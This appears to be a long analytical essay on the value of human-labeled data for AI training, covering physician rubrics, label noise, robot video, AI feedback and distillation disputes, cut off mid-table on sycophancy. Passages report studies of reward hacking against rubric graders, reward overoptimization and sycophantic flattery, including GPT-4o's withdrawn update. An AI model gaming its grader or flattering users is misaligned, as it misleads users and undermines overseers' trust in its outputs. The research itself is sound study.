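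HealthBench grades answers in health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. The last two columns come from another medical test. On the hard questions, the model gained 16 points with the machine drafts and 17.7 with the physicians' rubrics. The corrections helped more on HealthBench as a whole and on reasoning, but the drafts did better on safety.

The drafts also relied on physicians' work, because GPT-5.1 was given the majority verdict of three physicians on each pair of answers before it wrote a rubric. The experiment therefore measures only what the physicians' editing added, not their whole contribution. Their verdicts matched the original users' choices only 60 to 64% of the time, so laypeople would have given the model quite different guidance.

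The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or $24 an hour. They spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each question, which covered three comparisons and at least two reviews of the rubric, so each judgment took about a minute. Physicians with more time might have improved the rubrics, but a few large hospitals could supply even ten times the hours without a national program.

### The same annotators with better tools

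*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how people should check the comparisons from public datasets used to train reward models. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not raise the score above the starting model's, while adding checked ones kept raising it. In a smaller test, checking by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and checking by people raised it by 2.3.

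The most useful test for a labor program kept the people the same. The annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons, with more help each time:

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

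The full procedure required annotators to look up facts, have an AI assistant run any code, and make the final decision themselves. It produced eight times the gain of unaided labeling. That smaller gain may be due to chance, because models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. If this holds elsewhere, a center that hires more annotators and shows them only the two answers will get very little for the money. But the scores measure reward models, and a better reward model doesn't always improve the chatbot by the same amount.

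Expertise also changes the labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the judgments of screened experts and ordinary online workers. The two groups often disagreed about individual answers, but their labels ranked the competing models in the same order. A developer choosing between models could therefore save money by hiring nonexperts. A reward model, however, learns from each label, so those disagreements can affect its training. Three AI judges agreed with the nonexperts 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, so a developer that uses such judges to screen expert labels may discard some of the expert judgments it paid for.

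### When more labels make up for bad ones

Random mistakes are the best case for adding workers. Suppose people prefer answer A with probability p, and a fraction η of the labels end up reversed at random. The data then shows A winning with probability

η + (1 − 2η)p

If p is 0.9 and η is 0.3, A wins 66% of the time in the data, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 40 points to 16. In general, the lead shrinks to 1 − 2η times its original size, and a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels to detect it as reliably (and more when the true preference is strong).

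| Labels reversed at random | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 39% | 21 times |

The last row is there because *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are noisy. The estimate may count some honest disagreement as noise. If it is roughly right, cleaning such data would help far more than doubling it.

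In training experiments, noisy labels make models worse. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) compares clean labels with labels deliberately reversed at two rates, and every training method performed worse as the noise increased. Software can recover some of the loss. For *PLC-DPO* (2026), researchers reversed 5 to 30% of the labels used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, an even smaller model. A method that estimates which labels are backward performed best at every noise level.

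The mistakes in real datasets aren't always random. If random mistakes had been the only problem with the 12 million extra comparisons, adding them should have improved the reward model. Liu and colleagues later got a better model by reversing many of the labels that had failed their checks and adding those comparisons back, which suggests that many of the labels were consistently backward.

### Training on tasks that experts build

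Surge AI's experiments show that a small set of expert tasks can improve a model substantially. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with expert rubrics, and the share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% scored by a model about 60 times larger without this training. Qwen3-4B also gained 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside tests of instruction following. At the market prices Barber and Denain report, 900 tasks would cost roughly $180,000 to $1.8 million.

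A larger model also improved. GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 355 billion parameters, made one training pass through the tasks in Surge's simulated company. Its success rate on new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests of software tool use rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

But neither experiment included a matching run on tasks made by nonexperts or machines, so the results show that the tasks work without showing that experts had to make them. The Qwen3-4B result also comes from a single training run, and Surge sells this kind of data.

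Another vendor, Handshake, tested machine-written rubrics in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). A language model drafted several rubrics for each task, kept the one that best separated strong answers from weak ones, and repaired its gaps. The correlation between rankings of the same eight answers under the machine's rubrics and the experts' averaged only 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. Yet training Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health questions with the machine's rubrics raised its score under physicians' criteria by 20.5%, so a rubric evidently doesn't have to match an expert's to be useful. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't train a model on the experts' rubrics for comparison, and they still advise having experts review the machine's.

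The main weakness of machine-written rubrics seems to be in what they require. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that its machine-written finance rubrics included 41 to 81% of the experts' criteria with the correct values, depending on the test. Other methods usually named the right item, such as a company's debt ratio, but without the correct figure. Generating more rubrics doesn't solve this. In *RubricBench* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged answers slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with 4. A few human-written criteria worked better than full machine-written sets.

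Experts don't have to write every rubric from scratch. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects relevant criteria for each health question from a reusable set. Models trained this way did better than those trained on machine-generated rubrics and about as well as those trained on HealthBench's individually written ones. The 119 principles in the physician experiment worked similarly. Both results suggest that expert knowledge is valuable but that a large expert workforce is less necessary.

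### LIMA and "less is more"

The idea that a small, well-chosen dataset can be enough goes back to LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) summarizes their hypothesis that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that a few good examples can therefore bring out that ability. According to *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025), 750 of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote the other 250. If each of those 250 took an hour, one person could write them in about six weeks.

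Later work supports a narrower version of LIMA's "less is more" claim. *RAISE* (2025) finds that choosing a small part of a dataset helps most when the rest is poor. When researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu3, an already good dataset, no method of choosing 1% of the examples did as well as using all of them. With 5%, two methods did slightly better than the full set. LIMA was right that most examples can be redundant, but the gains from using fewer examples come partly from leaving out bad ones.

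LIMA also concerned written answers, and a model can learn only so much by copying good ones. Before their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy physicians' rubrics. The model's score on the training questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it made no lasting progress on new questions. The rubrics became useful when the model practiced by writing its own answers and receiving a score for each. A thousand examples may teach a model how an assistant should sound without teaching it to judge which symptoms are urgent.

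### Returns to more video in robotics

Robotics is the field where mass labor looks most useful, because the web contains a lot of text but few records of exactly how hands move. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, pretrained a robot-control model on first-person videos of people working, using software to estimate the position of their wrists and fingers. It then fine-tuned the model on robot demonstrations of tasks such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps. The robot's average completion score, where 1 means a finished task, was 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

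The model's error in predicting hand movements followed a simple curve:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

Here L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a square. D is probably in thousands of hours, which gives:

| Hours of video | Predicted error | Reduction per extra 1,000 hours since the previous row |
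|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0240 | – |
| 2,000 | 0.0219 | 0.0021 |
| 4,000 | 0.0198 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0171 | 0.0005 |
| 20,000 | 0.0150 | 0.0002 |

Every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, and Zheng and colleagues therefore see no diminishing returns. For whoever pays the workers, however, returns diminish quickly, because the last 10,000 hours reduced the error about as much as the second thousand. But the work is cheap: Gao Bo, a woman in her 50s in Shandong whom Rest of World interviewed, earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour for filming her own housework. At her wage, those last 10,000 hours would cost about $30,000, before equipment and processing.

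*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a stricter test of the same idea. Researchers varied the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data, the model and the number of training steps the same. Success on four real tasks rose with each of the four increases in video.

Video of people can train a robot better than demonstrations on the robot itself. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot trained on half an hour of human video served bread with 95% success, compared with 65% after half an hour of remote-control demonstrations. This was only one task, and *EgoStudy* (2026) cautions that differences between human and robot movement can limit what carries over. In *EgoHumanoid* (2026), a robot was best at delivering a pillow when each training batch had twice as much human data as robot data. For finer work, such as moving toys, the reverse ratio worked best.

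### Robot data as a jobs program

Chinese local governments have put a lot of effort into the remote-control method. They have opened dozens of robot training centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026). The Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes one in Beijing that covers 10,000 square meters and reproduces 16 settings at full size. At a center planned in Fujian, operators in virtual reality headsets will guide robots through thousands of repetitions of jobs like stacking cups, the company's chief executive told China Daily (2026). If the bread result holds for other tasks, some of the money for these centers would be better spent on cameras for people who are already working.

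The largest project takes that approach. The online retailer JD.com and the city government of Suqian plan to collect 10 million hours of robot training data over two years. JD.com wants to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers. Rest of World reports that residents film their chores and that workers at a care home and a kiwifruit farm wear cameras on their heads.

If all 600,000 took part, each would need to record only about 17 hours. About 3,300 people could produce the same total by filming six hours a day, 250 days a year. The larger group would probably be more useful because it would show more kinds of homes and objects. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found this variety matters more than repeated demonstrations. A city government that can reach hundreds of thousands of households has an advantage in collecting this data, and the workers need no special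 training.

However, NVIDIA's curve can't continue to 10 million hours. With the rounded numbers in the formula, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours. The rounding makes that point very uncertain, but the curve has to flatten somewhere, because no model predicts people's movements perfectly. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the approach is "not a super-crazy idea" but "just very unproven".

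Other countries can do this too. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras on the job, and that AI companies buy the footage.

### When chips are the tighter limit

According to Lambert, Chinese developers say computing power limits them more than data does. More human data could help them use their chips better. Lyu and colleagues tested this by giving every training run the same amount of compute, enough to practice 40,000 questions, counting repeats. A model could practice each of 1,000 questions 40 times or each of 20,000 questions twice. Scores rose with the number of different questions, although most of the improvement came by 5,000. A developer with few chips should therefore prefer new questions to more practice on old ones.

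But the same budget also limits how many questions are worth buying. If a government delivered more than 40,000, the model could not practice each one even once, and the developer would have to leave some unused or find more chips.

Robot data reaches this limit sooner. Nvidia trained its model on 256 GB200 chips, in 100,000 steps of 8,192 samples, or 819 million samples. The 20,854 hours of training video contain about 2.25 billion frames, so the samples can have started from at most about a third of them. Skipping frames does little harm because neighboring frames are nearly identical. But Suqian's 10 million hours would be 480 times as much video, and most of it would add nothing without a much longer training run. China's humanoid robot companies depend on Nvidia for AI chips and software, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*.

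None of these experiments shows that human data is the scarcest input. To test that, researchers would have to spend the same extra money on data in one run and on chips in another, then compare the models. Spending $15,173 on physicians' time noticeably improved a small model, which makes their time seem good value, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test what the same money would have achieved on chips.

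### Where more people would help

More data may keep helping for longer in software and mathematics than in matters of taste. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which reward models kept improving with more comparisons when one answer was objectively correct, but not when the choice was subjective. However, writing hard problems takes a lot of skill, and few people in a large general workforce have it.

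Medicine has the best controlled evidence among the professions, and it favors using a modest number of physicians whose judgments developers can reuse. Law has much less. *PRBench* (2025) provides expert criteria for legal and financial questions but does not test training on them. In Rubricon's tests, machine-written rubrics agreed with the experts more closely on these questions than on health questions (a correlation of 0.52 versus 0.39). But for the legal and financial questions, the machine also had access to the experts' step-by-step reasoning, so law may not be easier to automate.

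Low-resource languages may have the most to gain from ordinary educated workers, because they have so little data. On a curve like NVIDIA's, the value of one more hour is inversely proportional to the number of hours already collected. When the research paper on India's IndicVoices dataset came out, the median language in it had 73 transcribed hours. If speech recognition follows a similar curve, adding an hour to those 73 would reduce the error about 270 times as much as adding an hour to 20,000. Transcribing the rest of the IndicVoices recordings would take 17 people about a year and would multiply the total transcribed hours by 4.5, or slightly more than two doublings.

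## What can replace human data

Hiring more people makes sense only if a machine can't do the same work for less. In the experiment with physicians' rubrics, GPT-5.1 had already written the first drafts. Developers are trying to automate most other kinds of human data too. They can have a program check the answers, have a model grade or write the training material, or copy the outputs of a competitor's stronger model.

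### A program as the grader

A verifiable reward lets a model train without anyone rating its attempts. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on the usual written demonstrations.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each incorrect one, plus a separate reward for using the right format. The training program then compared each score with the others for the same question:

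A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's score, m is the average of the 16 scores, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. If only one answer is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. Tasks that a model always passes or always fails are useless for training because every score equals the average.

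DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, so the program scored about 5.3 million answers. At two minutes per answer, people would have needed about 177,000 hours, or 89 of them working for a year. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper.)

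People still wrote most of the problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, the company used 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and contests, 17,000 programming-contest questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Much of this material already existed, so DeepSeek didn't have to commission it. Some programming contests don't publish their tests, so an older DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests for them. DeepSeek kept the tests that passed programs known to be correct and failed faulty ones, so even the model-written tests depended on programs from earlier contestants.

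R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages in one answer. Training with automatic checks had improved its mathematics but had not taught it to write answers that people like. To fix this, annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more natural style, a model imitated their rewriting, and annotators checked the results. This and other later training raised the AIME score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates how often people would prefer a model's answers, from 24.7 to 87.6.

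### Work without a simple check

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to verify. Software such as Lean can check a proof if the model writes it in a formal language. No such software exists for a treatment plan or a legal memo, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* puts the vast majority of real-world tasks among those that can't be checked this way.

By late 2026, researchers were using rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to non-verifiable tasks. For example, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer et al., 2026) uses guidance from subject-matter experts to train agents.

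Applying a rubric is now very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on part of a set of 402 prompts, which had an average of 7.44 criteria each, all selected or edited by experts. Grading with an AI judge cost about $12 for the whole run. The model's average score on the remaining prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the paper picked the best checkpoint using those same prompts, which biases the result upward. If an expert needed five minutes per criterion, the roughly 3,000 criteria would take 250 hours and cost $25,000 at $100 an hour, about 2,000 times as much as the grading.

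Models can write the criteria too. *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data vendor Scale AI, compares several ways of training a small model on health questions:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives an overall score | 23.9% |
| AI judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
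| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The human-written rubrics did no better than machine-written ones when the machine had a good reference answer. A physician who writes or approves one answer may therefore contribute nearly as much as one who writes a whole rubric, in less time. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces more of the human work by having a model search for evidence and turn it into criteria. The model being trained can do this itself. The method needed only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples.

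These methods stop working when the model learns to get higher scores from the grader without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. Three leading models then rechecked the criteria that the grader newly credited the model with meeting. On medical questions, the share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

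In about a third of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion required several things and the answer had only some of them. A better grader makes fewer of these mistakes, but it can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw only the answers preferred the original. The trained model had learned to cover more points, but its answers had become less accurate and less concise. Someone has to notice these problems and write criteria that penalize them. Scale has an interest in this conclusion because it sells that kind of work, but the experiment does show why the work is needed.

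### Grading from written principles

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, uses a model instead of people to compare answers. Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where it started with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful and used about ten written principles to make it less harmful.

The team first gave the model requests meant to provoke bad behavior, such as one for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The model answered, criticized its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. After several rounds, the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The team used these choices to train a reward model in the usual way.

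Workers who compared the results preferred this model to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. That training typically needed tens of thousands of such labels. But people still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and crowdworkers had written many of the provocative requests.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a direct comparison at Google. They trained models on human or AI preferences and asked people to judge the results:

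| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | people preferred the AI-feedback model 50% of the time |
| Helpful conversation | people preferred the AI-feedback model 52% of the time |
| Harmless conversation | 88% of answers harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback |

The first two results are statistical ties. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining human and AI labels was no better than using human labels alone. But these are everyday tasks that any careful reader can judge, so the results are little evidence of whether a model can replace a cardiologist.

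*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. More labels can average out noise but not bias. If an AI judge gives long answers slightly higher scores, a model trained on a million of its labels will learn to write long answers. Human annotators can share biases too, so the difference is one of degree.

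Developers can correct some of the bias with a small number of human judgments. Suppose an AI judge picks model A over model B in 60% of 100,000 comparisons. People judge 1,000 of the same comparisons, disagree with the AI on 10% of them, and pick A 5 percentage points less often than the AI did. The developer subtracts the 5 points and gets 55%, an estimate about as precise as one from 2,500 human judgments, so the method saves 60% of the human work. It would have saved nothing if people had disagreed with the AI on 25% of the comparisons.

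Leading developers mostly keep secret how they currently combine human data with its substitutes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reports that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. DeepSeek was unusually open about R1. To train the reward model for helpfulness, it made 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times. The final stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 because more training on them could lead to reward hacking.

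### Training text written by models

A model can also write its own training examples, known as synthetic data. For R1, DeepSeek had an earlier version of the model write several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct, readable ones, which left about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, translation and similar tasks, where people checked at least some of the model's output.

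The full set of about 800,000 examples contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens. Writing it by hand would take about 6,500 people a full year, assuming 2,000 words a day per person and three-quarters of a word per token. No government would want to organize this now. But the method depends on knowing which answers are correct, so it works best in subjects where a program can already grade them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company still used human annotation where it lacked a reliable reward.

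### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse one expensive query many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation, describes an early case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

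For small models, distillation can work better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained several small models on R1's outputs, and they outperformed small models trained with R1's reinforcement learning method, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*. A weak model presumably finds too few good solutions on its own to learn much from them.

Distillation can supply very large amounts of training data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that DeepSeek was in effect using Claude as a reward model, so the teacher model can replace human graders as well as writers. If each exchange replaced 15 minutes of human writing, 16 million would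 replace 4 million hours, about as many as Mercor's payments to experts in the first half of 2026 would have bought at $100 an hour. Many of the exchanges were surely worth less than 15 minutes of an expert's time, but a state program would struggle to match that volume.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through resellers that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but call it the core of these companies' strategy. The skills they say DeepSeek copied include legal work and professional writing, which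 a vendor would otherwise need experts to teach.

Some details of the agencies' account are doubtful. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025, eight months after R1 first came out. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions, but can't have used it for the original R1.

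In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). American companies' terms of use restrict training competing models on their outputs, so the dispute is partly about how the Chinese companies got access.

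The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China make a slightly weaker claim, attributing "much" of China's apparent progress to distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

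The volume of queries shows that Chinese developers find distillation useful, but not how much of their progress it explains. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese developers can do. R1-Zero is some evidence for the developers' side, because most of its gain in mathematics came from practice with automatic checks. But R1-Zero may also have benefited from American outputs. DeepSeek admits that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, although it says it didn't add such answers deliberately in the last phase of pretraining.

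### Whether a copier can get ahead

A developer that only copies another model's answers will stay behind, because it can't query that model before gaining access. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, but the gap can be shorter for particular skills. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September 2026 that a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

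Zhipu probably couldn't distill Mythos Preview on a large scale, since the model wasn't generally available. It may have distilled weaker American models and then closed the rest of the gap with its own training. A lab that starts by distilling other models could eventually pass the leader this way. Its student model can combine the best skills of several teacher models, then train on new tasks with verifiable rewards, which don't limit the student to its teachers' level.

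A model that only grades another model's answers may not limit how good that model becomes, because judging is easier than writing. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model learned from scores given by an identical copy of its starting version. People preferred the trained model's outputs to the starting version's 66% of the time.

But to go further, the copier needs original tasks, reliable checks and a lot of computing power, all of which the leader is using too. The copier could also lose access to the teacher model. White House official Michael Kratsios argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other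 people's breakthroughs. A country with its own experts would face less of this risk, which is probably the best argument for keeping some domestic human data industry even if copying is cheaper.

### What is left for people

Automation replaces routine work first, and it has already displaced mothers who labeled data in China's county centers. Models now do most of the work of grading against a clear rubric, comparing everyday answers and writing ordinary examples. People are still needed to invent hard tasks, supply correct reference answers and notice what a rubric has missed, but few of the displaced labelers are qualified to do this.

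The experts face a related problem, because their corrections can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 yes-or-no answers, judges 90% of them correctly, and reverses every answer that seems wrong. If the model got 300 wrong, the reviewer misses 30 of them and spoils 70 correct ones, which leaves 100 errors instead of 300. If a better model got only 50 wrong, the same reviewer misses 5 and spoils 95, which doubles the errors to 100. The reviewer improves the data only if the model makes more mistakes than the reviewer does. As models improve, fewer and fewer qualified people meet that condition.

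Reviewers can stay useful for longer if they have more time, better tools or a model that points out possible mistakes. Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that people would need AI's help to supervise models that match or exceed human ability. They wanted to replace a large amount of ordinary labeling with a small amount of high-quality human oversight. A large country should have more of the few people who can still provide that oversight, but it would have to find them.

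All these substitutes also need chips. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security put the U.S. share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% in 2025 and China's at 14%. Human labor may therefore remain worth buying for longer in China than in the United States, at least where a few good tasks or corrections can greatly reduce the amount of practice a model needs.

Spending on human data has kept growing despite the substitutes. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, more than a year after R1-Zero, was higher than in all of 2025. Automated grading may have contributed to this growth, because a good task is worth more when a model can practice it thousands of times without a human grader. But AI budgets have grown too. Anthropic's compute bill is rising about fourfold a year, so human data could be receiving more money each year but a smaller share of the total.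 Mercor's growth also comes from selling expert work, so it is weak evidence of demand for the video and image labeling that seems to occupy most workers in China's pilot cities.

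## Preference data, alignment and state control over values

Alignment concerns whether a model does what people intend, which is separate from how capable it is. A model that writes excellent legal memos could still encourage a client to bring a hopeless lawsuit, because clients like encouragement. Developers use preference data partly to prevent this, but training on it can go wrong if the reward model predicts the raters' preferences badly, if the raters like a bad answer, or if the raters want something different from what the model's users want. Adding raters makes the reward model a better predictor but does much less to correct weaknesses that most raters share. Whether it makes the data more representative depends on who the added raters are.

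### Training too hard against a reward model

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it sometimes gives a high score to an answer that people would dislike. With enough training, the language model learns to exploit these mistakes rather than give answers people like. This form of reward hacking is called reward overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers were actually improving.

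The true reward, meaning the large model's score, followed a simple formula:

R = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the true reward gained since the start of training, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. Roughly, a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how soon the reward model's mistakes catch up with it. (The formula breaks down very close to d = 0.) With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, it gives:

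| Distance (d) | Divergence (d²) | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

The true reward peaks where log d equals a/b − 1, which is at d = 2.72 here. By d = 7.39 the whole gain is lost, and at d = 9 the model is worse than before training. In the experiments, the small reward model's score kept rising as the true reward fell, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the decline.

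Developers can stop training early or penalize drift from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. A better reward model allows more training before true reward declines. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak in true reward moves out to d = 4.48 and rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also help. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were little better than chance, and above that, more data led to higher true reward. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same ones four times made no difference. This supports hiring more raters, but the gains slow quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a similar experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of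 comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 1.02, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

A national program could produce 1.2 billion comparisons. At 1.5 minutes each, the time OpenAI's workers needed to compare book summaries, they would take 30 million hours. The 140,000 people who label data in China's first seven pilot cities could do that in less than six weeks. A plain log M curve fitted some of the results almost as well, and it would reduce the requirement to 150 million. Nobody has tested either curve at anywhere near that scale. According to Aouad and colleagues' analysis, the extra comparisons would be wasted unless the developer also let the model move further from its starting point.

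The formula also seems to hold for training methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

All three studies used an AI model to define the true reward. Aouad and colleagues also ran a version with random noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the same kind of curve still fitted. But real raters can share a bias, which would not average out as random noise does.

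### Raters who prefer agreement

One such weakness is that raters tend to favor sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. The best-known early evidence came from Sharma and colleagues in 2023. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training against a reward model sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

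In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users so much that its answers became unreliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. These included thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT's users, a group far larger than any workforce a government could hire, so the problem was clearly not the number of raters.

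Newer work suggests that raters do lean toward agreement, but only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. The Meta team used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid.

| Dataset | Raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
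|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
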